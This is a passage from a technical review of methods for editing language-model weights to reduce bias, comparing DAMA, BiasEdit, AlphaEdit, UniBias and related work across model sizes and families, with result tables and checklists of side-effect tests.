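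2DAMA preserves more factual gender information than DAMA with LEACE in all three models, but mostly because it also removes less of the stereotype. It is clearly more selective only in Llama 2 13B. In Llama 3 8B, it roughly halved the WinoBias stereotype gap, from 36.8 to 18.7 points, but the model's scores on the two ARC sets fell from 67.1% to 63.5% and from 39.9% to 37.9%.

### When a model no longer represents race

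Evidence from a different kind of training suggests that trying to correct a stereotype by making the model ignore the characteristic altogether can make stereotyping worse. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers.

The model was tested with two kinds of prompt. Explicit prompts asked, for example, how far it agreed that black is related to "revolver". Alignment reduced biased answers to these from 49.6% to 8.1%. Implicit prompts asked the model to match "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". An unbiased model would link "black" with the negative word half the time, but alignment raised the rate from 64.1% to 91.4%.

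To find out why, Sun and colleagues took the internal vectors for "black" and "white" from the smaller Llama 3 8B and inserted them into a question about whether a word referred to race or colour. The aligned model's vectors pushed the answer towards colour, while the base model's were nearly neutral. Sun and colleagues suggest that the aligned model's safeguards work only when it represents race. In prompts with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned 70B model gave biased answers only 38.5% of the time.

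They then tested this by restoring the racial meaning of "black" and "white". Replacing the vectors for these words with ones from the text "Race: black and white" reduced implicit bias in the aligned 8B model from 97.3% to 71.2%, and worked best in early layers. Fine-tuning the weights to strengthen this meaning also reduced the bias.

The high scores could also come from the model reading "black" as a colour. Many revolvers are black, and the word has negative meanings in English that come from the colour, as in "a black mood", so a model could make these matches without any stereotype about people. Stating in the prompt that the words were colours hardly changed the result (93.6%). The implicit test may therefore overstate racial bias.

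Even so, the study is evidence against erasing a concept. Removing race from a model's representations wouldn't remove the other associations of the word "black", and it might disable safeguards that depend on representing race. The evidence is indirect because the study examined alignment rather than a weight edit. A direct test would project out the race directions with a method like DAMA and run both kinds of prompt before and after the edit.

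### Damage from many edits

Most research on wider damage studies edits to facts. In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested edited models on tasks such as summarisation, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They found that editing even a few parameters can significantly affect general abilities, and that repeated edits can amplify the harm. This is closer to the opposite of Li and Gao's finding of no serious damage, although Li and Gao cite the paper as matching their result. Gu and colleagues also propose a remedy, RECT, which restricts the weight change and keeps over 94% of the editing performance.

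The damage can also accelerate as edits accumulate. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) tracks the condition number of the edited matrix, which measures how much the matrix can magnify a small disturbance. This number starts low, so early edits do little harm, but each further edit disturbs the model more as the number grows. Larger models generally lost more ability from the same number of edits. A model with 100 MEMIT edits stayed close to the original on other tasks when the paper's method for restraining these disturbances (PRUNE) was used.

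MEND, one of the two methods on which Xu and colleagues based BiasEdit's editor, caused marked damage after only 10 to 20 sequential edits. BiasEdit might not do the same, but its tests don't show whether it would, because they compute each edit separately and average the scores. A developer who wants to correct gender, then race, then religious bias in one model should measure the side effects after the last edit. After thousands of edits, models can also fail to retain the edited facts, according to *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024).

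#### Protecting what the model already does

A null-space constraint restricts an edit to directions that the inputs to be protected don't use. Let the columns of K₀ be the keys for those inputs. *AlphaEdit* (2024) multiplies each weight change Δ by a projection P for which PK₀ = 0. Then

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + ΔPK₀ = WK₀

so the layer's output on the protected keys stays the same, however large Δ is.

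In practice, the guarantee is only approximate, because keys from a varied sample of text use nearly every direction at least a little, leaving few completely free. *BetaEdit* (2026) measured how far AlphaEdit shifted the outputs for protected keys during 2,000 sequential edits to Llama3-8B. The shift grew as edits accumulated, and was often larger than with MEMIT, which has no null-space constraint. *BetaEdit* attributes this to AlphaEdit's use of an approximate null space.

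*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) largely confirmed the original results for 2,000 edits. In Llama3-8B, 99.3% of the edits succeeded on CounterFact, a set of deliberately false facts. But specificity, which measures how well closely related facts are left unchanged, fell from 89.5% to 69.0% in Llama3-8B, from 78.1% to 66.1% in GPT-2 XL, and from 83.4% to 75.7% in GPT-J. On another set, ZsRE, specificity rose slightly in all three models. One likely reason is that the CounterFact questions are much closer to the edited facts.

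Suresh and Hariharan then continued to 10,000 edits. Performance was stable up to 3,000 and got worse after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also reduced general ability and weakened the models' refusals of unsafe requests.

*On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) points out that the constraint can also weaken the edit. If all protected keys lie along (1, 0) and the edit is for the key (0.6, 0.8), projecting a simple rank-one edit leaves 0.8² = 64% of the intended change. For a key of about (0.95, 0.31), only about 10% remains. The original AlphaEdit includes the projection when it calculates its change, so it can compensate with a larger change, but it also penalises large changes.

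This constraint could be a serious obstacle to correcting a bias, because the keys for a bias come from ordinary text, such as a sentence about a nurse. If the protected sample contains many similar sentences, the constraint also protects the stereotype. Protecting only keys from prompts where the gender cue is legitimate, such as sentences about actresses, kings and boys, might work better. DAMA could then change the layer's output on other prompts while leaving these alone. If the keys for "nurse" and "actress" are very similar, though, the constraint would remove most of the edit.

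### What to test after an edit

1. Measure perplexity on ordinary text, and separately on text where the removed cue matters. An overall figure can miss a loss. In LLaMA 30B, DAMA improved perplexity while WinoBias accuracy fell by 7.3 points.

2. Run several benchmarks on which the original model scores well above chance, and include a test of whether it still refuses unsafe requests. Report how many answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right, because a small net change can conceal many changes in both directions.

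3. Check neighbouring biases, including the same bias in different words. In Xu and colleagues' synonym test, BiasEdit moved Mistral-7B's gender stereotype score further from 50, from 48.2 to 58.2. (The exact value, 58.17, appears three times in their table, so it could be a copying error.) In Llama 3 8B, DAMA reduced the effect of stereotypes but raised the general lean towards "he" from 0.082 to 0.144. Fairness Pruning sometimes reduced one bias score and raised another.

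4. Test legitimate uses of the removed cue. For gender, these include sentences about boys and actresses. For anchored bias, they include questions whose answer is "A" and sentences about exam grades. For sycophancy, they include conversations in which the user is right.

5. Have the model write free text, and compare the results for different groups. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated BiasEdit only on scoring sentences, and say that generated text would be a more appropriate test for chat models. Use indirect prompts as well as direct questions about a group, since the two can give opposite results.

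6. Fine-tune the edited model on an ordinary task and repeat the tests. Give the original model the same fine-tuning. If bias rises only in the edited model, the old behaviour is probably returning. If it rises in both, the new training data may be adding it.

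## Repeating a fix in smaller and larger models of one family

A weight change that corrects a bias in one model can't be copied to a smaller or larger version of it, but the method that produced the change can sometimes be repeated. Li and Gao's method for correcting anchored bias gave high scores at three of GPT-2's four sizes. DAMA reduced gender bias at all four sizes of LLaMA, although by one measure it removed far less bias from the largest model than from the smallest.

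### Why the weight change can't be copied

GPT-2's value vectors have a different length at each model size, so a change calculated for one size doesn't fit another. The number of rows in an MLP layer also differs. Row 3713 matters most for anchored bias in Medium, but an MLP layer in Small has only 3,072 rows.

An edit couldn't simply be copied to another model even if the two models' weight matrices had the same shapes, because the order of the neurons in an MLP doesn't affect its output. Swapping neurons 5 and 900 in a layer, moving each key together with its value, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so neuron 5 in one model needn't correspond to neuron 5 in another. Directions in the residual stream are almost as arbitrary. Rotating the stream and all the weight vectors that act on it would leave every dot product unchanged, apart from the effects of layer normalisation. A direction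 that separates "he" from "she" in one model may therefore mean nothing in another.

A recipe avoids these problems if it refers to things that every model has. For example, Li and Gao's formula uses the unembedding vector of "A", which has the right length at every model size. A recipe can also give a layer's position as a relative depth, so that the tenth of 12 layers matches the 40th of 48, both 83% of the way up.

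The strength of the edit is harder to carry over. In the earlier example, a neuron firing at 0.2 raised "B" by 7.2 relative to "A". If the chosen neuron in another model fires at only 0.05, the same settings raise it by only 1.8, and getting back to 7.2 would take λ₁ + λ₂ = 36 instead of 9. The final layer normalisation adds to the problem because it divides by the size of the stream, which can also differ between models.

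### Anchored bias at four sizes of GPT-2

The table shows how often each unedited model answered "A" and where the search found the bias. The right answer was never "A", and layer numbers start at 0.

| | Small | Medium | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 355 million | 774 million | 1.5 billion |
| Lisa and Rachel, 2 options (% "A") | 45.5 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 85.8 |
| Logic puzzles, 3 options (% "A") | 63.0 | 94.0 | 100.0 | 17.0 |
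| Years, 4 options (% "A") | 32.1 | 95.0 | 99.5 | 98.0 |
| ARC-Challenge, 4 options (% "A") | 54.6 | 91.6 | 97.6 | 69.9 |
| CommonsenseQA, 5 options (% "A") | 34.8 | 81.5 | 99.6 | 97.7 |
| Layers found | 9 of 12 | 20 of 24 | 34 of 36 | 37, 38 and 44 of 48 |
| Relative depth | 83% | 88% | 97% | 79%, 81% and 94% |
| Main rows | 1853 | 3713 | 1541 | 4191 (layer 38), 4967 (layer 44) |

The bias is strongest in Large on all five sets and weaker in XL than in Medium on three of them, so it doesn't grow steadily with size. XL's bias also varies a great deal with the kind of question. It answered "A" to all 80 questions made of random words but to only 17% of the logic puzzles, less than the third expected from random guessing among three letters. (Some of its other answers may have been words such as "The" rather than letters.) This variation is hard to reconcile with Li and Gao's conclusion that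 the bias is insensitive to the content of the prompt.

Larger models also gained less from worked examples. With one example in the prompt, average accuracy was 46.7% in Small, 44.4% in Medium, 38.5% in Large and 23.3% in XL. With two examples, XL reached 32.6%, still the lowest of the four.

#### Late layers, but no fixed depth

In all four models, the layers that Li and Gao found are in the last quarter. Relative depth doesn't predict the exact layer, though. The chosen layer in Small is 83% of the way through the model, which corresponds to layer 19 in Medium, layer 29 in Large and layer 39 in XL. That is one layer off in Medium, five off in Large, and one above the nearest chosen layer in XL. Relative depth can therefore narrow the search to a quarter of the layers, but a search is still needed. The "last quarter" rule was itself drawn from these four results, so it needs testing on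 other models.

The rows also promote different kinds of token. Small's row 1853 promotes words that begin sentences, Medium's row 3713 promotes "a", "an", "another" and "some", and Large's row 1541 promotes "A" and fragments that start with that letter, such as "Aires" and "Aus". The same behaviour may therefore have partly different causes at each size, which is another reason to repeat the search.

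The search can also return rows with no obvious connection to "A". Two more rows in Large passed the search 70% and 55% of the time, although the tokens they promote most include "romeda", "maxwell" and "reply".

#### The same strength, with different results

The next table gives accuracies on the larger part of each question set. Li and Gao tried the same strengths at every model size. Since the edit probably contained the right letter for each question, these figures measure how well a row can push the model towards a given letter.

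| Model and row | Lisa and Rachel, λ₂ = 8 | Logic puzzles, λ₂ = 8 | Years, λ₂ = 8 | ARC-Challenge, λ₂ = 8 | CommonsenseQA, λ₂ = 8 | CommonsenseQA, λ₂ = 6 | CommonsenseQA, λ₂ = 4 | CommonsenseQA, λ₂ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 1853 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 64.9 | 1.0 |
| Medium, 3713 | 99.4 | 97.1 | 30.6 | 56.8 | 26.9 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Large, 1541 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.7 | 99.7 | 97.8 | 86.8 | 39.5 |
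| XL, 4191 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 94.9 | 97.4 | 96.5 | 82.5 | 43.2 | 6.5 |
| XL, 4967 | 98.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 94.8 | 85.5 | 57.4 | 13.8 |

The edit has less effect in Medium, and the activation might explain why. Medium's row 3713 passed the search only 79% of the time, compared with 100% for the main rows in Small and Large, which suggests that its neuron contributes little on some questions. The size of the original bias doesn't explain the difference, because Medium's bias is weaker than Large's on every set.

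The recipe failed on most of Medium's question sets when re-run at the same strength, but a higher setting might have worked. Medium's accuracy on CommonsenseQA was still rising quickly at the top of the range, from 14.2% at λ₂ = 7 to 26.9% at λ₂ = 8, and Li and Gao didn't go beyond 8. They also don't report editing several rows at once, which might have helped too.

Results from the larger models are further evidence that the edit changed from question to question. Li and Gao's list of what each edited row promotes has "C" first for XL's row 4191. Yet editing that row gave a score of 100% on the Lisa and Rachel questions, where the answer is always "B".

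Li and Gao did not test any model larger than XL. They suggest studying the LLaMA families next, and ask whether the bias disappears in larger models and, if so, why.

### DAMA from 7 to 65 billion parameters

Limisiewicz and colleagues repeated causal tracing on all four LLaMA models. In models with more layers, the pattern appeared in higher layers. The MLPs with the most influence on gender bias were in the lowest 15% of layers and between the 65th and 93rd percentiles of depth. DAMA edits those in the upper range.

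| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B | LLaMA 30B | LLaMA 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers edited | 21–29 of 32 | 26–36 of 40 | 39–55 of 60 | 52–71 of 80 |
| Directions removed per layer | 256 of 4,096 | 512 of 5,120 | 1,024 of 6,656 | 2,048 of 8,192 |
| Effect of stereotype, a_s | 0.235 → −0.005 | 0.270 → 0.148 | 0.265 → 0.105 | 0.249 → 0.185 |
| Reduction in a_s | 102% | 45% | 60% | 26% |
| General lean towards "he", b | 0.072 → −0.006 | 0.070 → 0.059 | 0.092 → 0.059 | 0.095 → 0.100 |
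| WinoBias stereotype gap (points) | 40.3 → 31.5 | 35.7 → 31.1 | 36.0 → 26.7 | 35.7 → 27.2 |
| SS (gender) | 71.9 → 69.3 | 71.4 → 68.6 | 68.4 → 65.7 | 69.5 → 67.1 |

Whether DAMA works less well in larger models depends on the measure. Judged by the effect of stereotypes on pronouns (a_s), it works much less well in the 65B model than in the 7B model. But the stereotype score (SS) fell by 2.4 to 2.8 points at every size, and the WinoBias gap fell almost as much in the 65B model (8.5 points) as in the 7B model (8.8 points). The 13B model did worst on WinoBias.

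The lower a_s result in the 65B model could still be a real effect of scale. A larger model may carry the stereotype through more layers or attention heads, leaving enough of it outside the edited MLPs to affect the pronoun.

Tuning could also explain the difference between model sizes. Limisiewicz and colleagues describe their search over layers and directions as coarse, and they re-tuned the settings for each model size. The chosen edits raised perplexity by about 11% in the 7B model but only 3% in the 65B model. A stronger edit might therefore have removed more of the stereotype from the larger model. However, the 65B model had already lost more accuracy on ARC-Easy than the smaller ones, which leaves less room for a stronger edit.

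The amount of data is a third possible cause. DAMA estimates eight times as many directions per layer in the 65B model as in the 7B model. If the set of professions stayed the same, there was less data for each direction, and more of the directions may have nothing to do with gender.

Chance is harder to rule out because the variation between runs in the larger models is unknown. In the five runs on the 7B model, a_s had a standard deviation of 0.004 after the edit. Variation of that size couldn't explain the difference between 102% and 26%.

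The decline also doesn't appear in every family. In *Dual Debiasing*, DAMA removed more of the stereotype effect from Llama 2 13B than from Llama 2 7B.

### Other comparisons across sizes

In an earlier experiment on GPT-2, larger models benefited less. Yang, Yi and colleagues (2022) introduced UDDIA, a run-time method that leaves the saved weights unchanged, in *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization*. As the model writes, UDDIA measures how differently its next-word probabilities relate to groups such as men and women. If the difference passes a threshold, UDDIA adjusts constants in the model, known as bias terms, until the difference falls below the threshold. It restores the original constants before the next prompt.

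Larger unedited models showed greater differences between texts about men and women on some measures, including sentiment, but a smaller difference in toxicity. UDDIA reduced bias at every size, but by less in the larger models. Yang and colleagues leave open whether anyone could debias a model as large as GPT-3.

One possible reason is that UDDIA adjusts a smaller share of a larger model. It changes only the constants in a layer, whose number grows in proportion to the layer's width, while the number of weights in the layer's matrices grows with the square of the width, so doubling the width halves the share that UDDIA can change. This share seems to matter. In the smallest GPT-2, adjusting all 12 layers lowered a combined score for bias in the generated text from about 3.7 to 2.1, but adjusting only the top three lowered it to 3.3. Larger models may also need a different learning rate and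 threshold, since the values that Yang and colleagues list are for the smallest model.

*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested BiasEdit on two sizes of GPT-2, using BiasEdit's official code and settings. The overall stereotype score (SS) fell from 62.7 to 53.9 in Medium and from 64.3 to 54.2 in Large, while the language modelling score (LMS) fell by 2.6 and 3.1 points. The fix therefore held up well in the larger model, although Large is only about twice the size of Medium and BiasEdit computes its edits from the test sentences.

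BiasUnlearn, the paper's method, did better in both models. It uses LoRA to make stereotyped sentences less likely and anti-stereotyped ones more likely, and it penalises changes to predictions on unrelated text. SS ended at 50.8 in Medium and 50.6 in Large, and LMS fell by only 0.2 and 0.3 points.

BiasUnlearn has a feature that could help any recipe work at a new model size. Once the SS for one type of bias drops below 50, the program swaps the two sets of sentences and trains in the opposite direction. The amount of correction then depends on each model's response and doesn't have to be guessed in advance. Liu and colleagues say that results on "the development set" trigger the swap, but they also use StereoSet's development set as their test set. If these are the same sentences, the method was steering towards the test score, and results close to 50 are less impressive. On the gender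 pairs in CrowS-Pairs, which played no part in training, SS fell from 59.2 to 52.3 in Medium and to 53.0 in Large.

*BiasFreeBench* (2025) compared seven ways of reducing bias in five sizes of a more recent model family, Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Three of them train the model: supervised fine-tuning, DPO (training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers) and task vectors, the approach behind Bias Vector. Their average result was also fairly stable across sizes, while the four prompting methods improved steadily as the models grew. *BiasFreeBench* suggests that training depends mainly on the quality and coverage of its data, whereas prompting benefits from a larger model's knowledge and reasoning. Because the training result is an average over three methods, it doesn't show that task vectors alone work equally well at every size.

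Among the edits to individual heads and neurons, soft pruning reduced the BBQ bias score by similar amounts in LLaMA models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Fairness Pruning gave inconsistent results in both the 1B and 3B models.

### Moving a fix to a new size

1. **Check that the bias exists.** Measure it again in the new model, in more than one format. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) correlated measured bias with parameter count across models of several families. In the comparative format, nine of 15 correlations were statistically significant, and in all nine larger models showed more bias. In the isolated format, only one of 15 was. A developer who used only one format could get the wrong idea of how much there is to correct.

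2. **Scale the depth to narrow the search.** For a late-layer bias like the one in GPT-2, start with the last quarter of the layers. For gender bias in a LLaMA-like model, start between the 65th and 93rd percentiles. These ranges are not interchangeable, since the layer that Li and Gao found in GPT-2 Large is at 97%. Include a few layers outside the range as a check.

3. **Locate the bias again.** Run the original selection rule on the new model, using questions set aside for this purpose. Look at which tokens the selected rows promote, and zero each row before rewriting it, to check that it contributes to the bias.

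4. **Set the strength by its effect.** Choose a target, such as equal average logits for the option letters, and increase the edit until it reaches the target on separate questions. If the best value is at the end of the range, extend the range. The number of neurons or directions also needs a new choice, because 40 neurons are a smaller share of a larger model.

5. **Repeat all the side-effect tests.** A good result at one size doesn't guarantee even the right direction at another. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) applied several debiasing techniques to ten models, and LMS fell in seven of them. In Qwen-3B, SS rose as well, so on average the model became both more biased and less coherent. That average includes effects on types of bias that the techniques weren't targeting, which is a good reason to test those too.

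### An experiment to separate scale from tuning

The existing results can't show whether larger models are harder to correct or whether researchers found worse settings for them. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by re-running one recipe at every size and re-tuning its settings each time. The Pythia family would suit this experiment because its models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the same text in the same order.

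The researchers would first choose settings on a small model and write them as rules that specify a range of relative depths, a share of the directions in each layer and a target for the remaining bias. They would apply these rules unchanged to every larger model. Separately, they would search for new settings at each size, trying the same number of combinations each time, say 30. Both approaches would use the same prompts and five random seeds, and the final test would use new questions.

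The comparison should hold the edit's damage to general performance constant across model sizes. At each size, the researchers could strengthen the edit until perplexity rises by 2%, then measure the remaining bias. They should also report the losses on question answering, since most of the damage to LLaMA 65B would not have shown up in perplexity alone.

If the fixed rules work less well as models grow but the re-tuned version doesn't, the problem is tuning. If both get worse, scale becomes the more likely cause, though the search may have been too coarse for the largest model. The researchers could test this by trying 120 combinations on that model instead of 30. A large improvement would mean the first search had missed good settings. If the result hardly changed, they could repeat the edit with several times as many prompts to find out whether the model only needed more data to estimate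 the directions.

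## Repeating a fix in other model families

Li and Gao tested only GPT-2 models, so their results don't show whether other families favour "A" or whether rewriting a row would help them. Many later models still have a position bias, but it is often smaller and may favour another option. BiasEdit reduced stereotypes in four families after its developers re-tuned it for each one. UniBias made one 8-billion-parameter model more consistent on most tests and another less consistent. Copying an edit's exact numbers is likely to work only between closely related models, such as a model and its fine-tuned versions.

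### Is the same bias there?

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, measured position bias in models much newer than GPT-2. They put the right answer to every MMLU question at A, then at B, C and D, and recorded the accuracy each time. The table gives the accuracy gap between the best and worst positions, in percentage points. "Reasoning" means they prompted the model to think step by step before answering.

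| Model | Direct answer | Direct, five examples | Reasoning | Reasoning, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

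Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have much less position bias, but their figures for direct answers don't support this well. DeepSeek-V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters and a gap of 8.1 points, while Qwen3-8B has a gap of 6.6. Reasoning made a clearer difference, reducing the gap in six of the eight models. DeepSeek-V3.2 had even less bias in its "thinking" mode, where it writes a long chain of reasoning before answering. A developer should therefore measure the bias in the mode that people will use, because a model that reasons first may need no edit.

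Qwen3-1.7B comes closest to GPT-2. With five worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy fell by 56.9 points when the right answer moved from A to B. Without the examples, it fell by only 15.3 points, so most of the gap came from the examples. Li and colleagues suggest that examples can introduce a bias if some letters are the right answer more often than others. It would make sense to balance the examples before editing any weights.

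The gap also depends on the language of the questions. With reasoning, Qwen3-32B had a gap of 2.9 points in English and 29.5 in Arabic, and GPT-5.2 had 3.6 in English and 20.8 in Chinese. The tests in other languages used 1,425 questions at each position, which is enough to rule out chance for gaps of 20 or 30 points but not for a gap of two. A developer who tested an edit only in English could miss most of the bias.

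#### Which option a model favours

Other families don't always favour "A". *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that when models write multiple-choice questions, LLaMA models tend to put the right answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B or C. Writing questions is a different task from answering them, so these preferences may not carry over. But *PageRecall* (2026) found a similar bias in a system that answers questions about research papers. It chose D for 22 of 50 questions, when an even spread would give about 12.

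If a model prefers D, subtracting the "A" vector from a row would slightly strengthen that preference. The edit that makes a row neutral between the option letters is a safer starting point, because it doesn't assume which letter the model prefers.

The bias may also depend more on an option's position in the list than on its letter. Li and colleagues always labelled the first option A, so the gaps they measured could come from either or both. In 2026, Zheng and colleagues tested the two separately in a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that they had trained to answer consistently. On JudgeBench, the model kept its choice in 79.0% of pairs when only the labels changed, but in 45.5% when only the order changed. Most of its remaining bias there came from position, which an edit to the letter "A" wouldn't correct.

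The components that produce the bias may also differ from GPT-2's. Yang and colleagues traced the effect of changing the option symbols to a small set of attention heads. The heads with the strongest effect tended to attend only to the symbols, while those with weaker effects spread their attention over the question and the options. Li and Gao considered MLPs more important in GPT-2, so anyone repeating their search in another family should include attention heads.

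### BiasEdit in four families

BiasEdit provides the broadest evidence that a method for editing stereotypes can work in different model families. The table gives the stereotype score (SS), ideally 50, before and after the edit.

| | GPT-2 Medium | Gemma-2B | Mistral-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 65.6 → 49.4 | 69.3 → 48.6 | 70.2 → 46.2 | 72.3 → 49.2 |
| Race | 61.6 → 56.3 | 64.2 → 55.9 | 65.0 → 51.5 | 65.0 → 53.5 |
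| Religion | 62.6 → 53.6 | 62.4 → 47.4 | 56.1 → 50.4 | 60.9 → 51.1 |
| Blocks edited | Last three | Second to last | Last three | Last two |

All 12 scores moved closer to 50, although language modelling got worse in every model. The method adapts well because it doesn't rely on a particular neuron or direction. The editor network takes a gradient from whichever model it is attached to, and the gradient shows which weights affect the imbalance in that model.

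Even so, Xu and colleagues re-tuned the method for each model. They trained a new editor, searched over three batch sizes and five strengths of the retention loss, and compared ten selections of blocks (layers), reporting the best selection for each model. If they chose it using the test items, the scores are somewhat inflated. The best selections for all four models fall within the last three blocks, so editing the last three blocks would be a reasonable rule to fix in advance for a fifth family.

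The same procedure can also affect one family very differently from the others. When Xu and colleagues trained editors on race items alone, the bias score ended between 53 and 55.3 in GPT-2 Medium, Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B. In Llama3-8B it overshot to 46.3, and the language modelling score fell by 20.8 points, compared with at most 6.3 in the other three. Training on all three kinds of bias together gave Llama3-8B a better result.

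On CrowS-Pairs, the scores of the three newer models fell from between 62.4 and 73.3 to between 48.9 and 54.9. This shows that the trained editors also work on another set of sentences, but BiasEdit again computed its edits from the sentences it was tested on.

The test with synonyms is harder to interpret. Llama3-8B's scores on the synonyms after the edit are 49.19, 53.51 and 51.14, and its scores on the original words are 49.18, 53.51 and 51.13. Two different sets of words are unlikely to produce such similar scores, so one row may be a copying error. Gemma-2B's figures don't have this problem. Its race score improved from 54.4 to 50.3 and its religion score from 58.9 to 54.8, while its gender score was already near 50 and stayed there.

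Few studies use the same settings across model families. ROBIN comes closest, because Jahan removed the same number of directions per head in BERT and GPT-2. The pronoun gap narrowed in both models. Fairness Pruning gave mixed results in Salamandra-2B, as it did in Llama.

### UniBias compared with training

UniBias masks attention heads and MLP value vectors that push the model towards the same answer on every input. Zheng and colleagues re-ran it in 2026 on three models, following its procedure for choosing components and thresholds. They compared it with methods that train the model, including their own PA-GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that shows the model each question with its options in several orders and rewards it for choosing the correct answer in every order.

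The table gives consistency in percent. In the first four benchmarks, the model picks the better of two texts, and a model that always chose the same letter would score 0. The other three benchmarks have four options, and the minimum score is 25.

| Model and method | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | PreferenceBench | RewardBench | GPQA | ARC-Challenge | TinyMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 25.2 | 34.8 | 22.6 | 31.5 | 40.0 | 82.5 | 68.9 |
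| Llama-3.1-8B, UniBias | 59.4 | 23.0 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 56.1 | 90.0 | 76.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PA-GRPO | 88.0 | 58.3 | 87.2 | 82.7 | 57.2 | 92.9 | 81.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 56.3 | 45.5 | 70.2 | 73.8 | 48.2 | 94.7 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, UniBias | 52.7 | 26.1 | 55.4 | 45.9 | 54.3 | 94.1 | 81.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, PA-GRPO | 86.4 | 70.0 | 89.6 | 88.9 | 72.4 | 97.5 | 88.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, original | 83.4 | 62.1 | 85.1 | 84.3 | 59.9 | 97.2 | 86.0 |
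| Qwen3-32B, UniBias | 85.6 | 64.0 | 91.1 | 85.9 | 68.9 | 95.8 | 89.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, PA-GRPO | 91.6 | 75.2 | 92.1 | 92.1 | 75.1 | 98.3 | 91.8 |

UniBias raised consistency on six of the seven benchmarks in Llama-3.1-8B and in Qwen3-32B, but on only two in Qwen3-8B. Neither size nor family explains the difference, because the Llama model is the same size as the smaller Qwen model and the larger Qwen model improved. UniBias picks the components to edit using a small set of examples, so repeating it with several such sets would show how much of the difference depends on the choice of examples. PA-GRPO improved all 21 results (seven benchmarks in three models), as did ordinary reinforcement learning without the reward for consistency.

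The comparison for Llama probably exaggerates the advantage of training. The original model's scores come from direct answers, and PA-GRPO's come from answers with reasoning. When the trained model also answered directly, it scored 89.9% on ARC-Challenge, 54.1% on GPQA and 77.9% on TinyMMLU. If UniBias's scores also come from direct answers, it did about as well on all three. Training still had a large lead on MT-Bench (85.5% to 59.4%).

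A fix can remove a model's average preference for one position without making its answers more reliable. On JudgeBench, UniBias reduced Llama's RStd, the spread in accuracy between positions, from 0.216 to 0.050, lower than PA-GRPO's 0.092, but consistency fell from 34.8% to 23.0%. This can happen if a model answers A in both orders for half of the questions and B in both orders for the rest. Its accuracy is 50% at each position, so RStd is zero, but it never chooses the same content in both orders.

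### A repair that seemed to fail on Llama

One informal study, posted on a forum in 2026, shows how a single setting can make a method appear to fail. It used a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned to give bad medical advice, which is a fault rather than a bias in the sense used here. The study ran the fine-tuned model and the original on the same prompt and replaced the outputs of selected attention heads in the fine-tuned model with those from the original.

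A search over 1,008 components selected 17 heads. On 36 new questions, safe answers rose from 3 to 27, compared with 30 for the original model. An automated judge rated the answers without information about which model wrote them.

On a Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model with the same fault, the search stopped after five components and the repair hardly worked. The cause was a limit on how far each component could shift the score on unrelated science questions. The limit depended on the model's own science score, and a setting that suited Qwen rejected nearly every component in Llama. The repair worked only after the author re-tuned the search, trying 13 configurations. The search then selected 14 components, and safe answers rose from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original.

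The repair changes activations, not weights, and needs both models in memory. If the fine-tuning altered only MLP matrices, as the study describes, the heads' stored weights were already identical in the two models, and copying them from one to the other would change nothing. The heads behaved differently because their inputs had changed. The study used one random seed, so its exact numbers are weak evidence.

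### Differences in construction that break a recipe

Activations in GPT-2 hardly go below zero, but the gated MLPs in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models multiply two responses, so their activations can be strongly negative. For example, if the gate receives 2 and the other response is −3, the activation is SiLU(2) × −3, or about −5.3. A row rewritten to favour "B" would then strongly disfavour it. Researchers have to check the activation's sign on many prompts, unless the edit works for either sign, as DAMA's projection does.

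**Shared key and value heads.** Several heads share a value matrix in Llama-3.1-8B, so a fix that edits one head's value matrix in GPT-2 should, in Llama, edit the head's rows in the output matrix instead.

Mixture-of-experts layers contain many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3-30B uses eight of 128 per token. Rewriting a row in one expert has no effect on tokens that go elsewhere, so the search must record which experts handle the token before the answer. A projection is easier to adapt. The layer's output is a weighted sum of the experts' outputs, so applying the same projection to every expert removes the direction from that sum, whichever experts the router picks.

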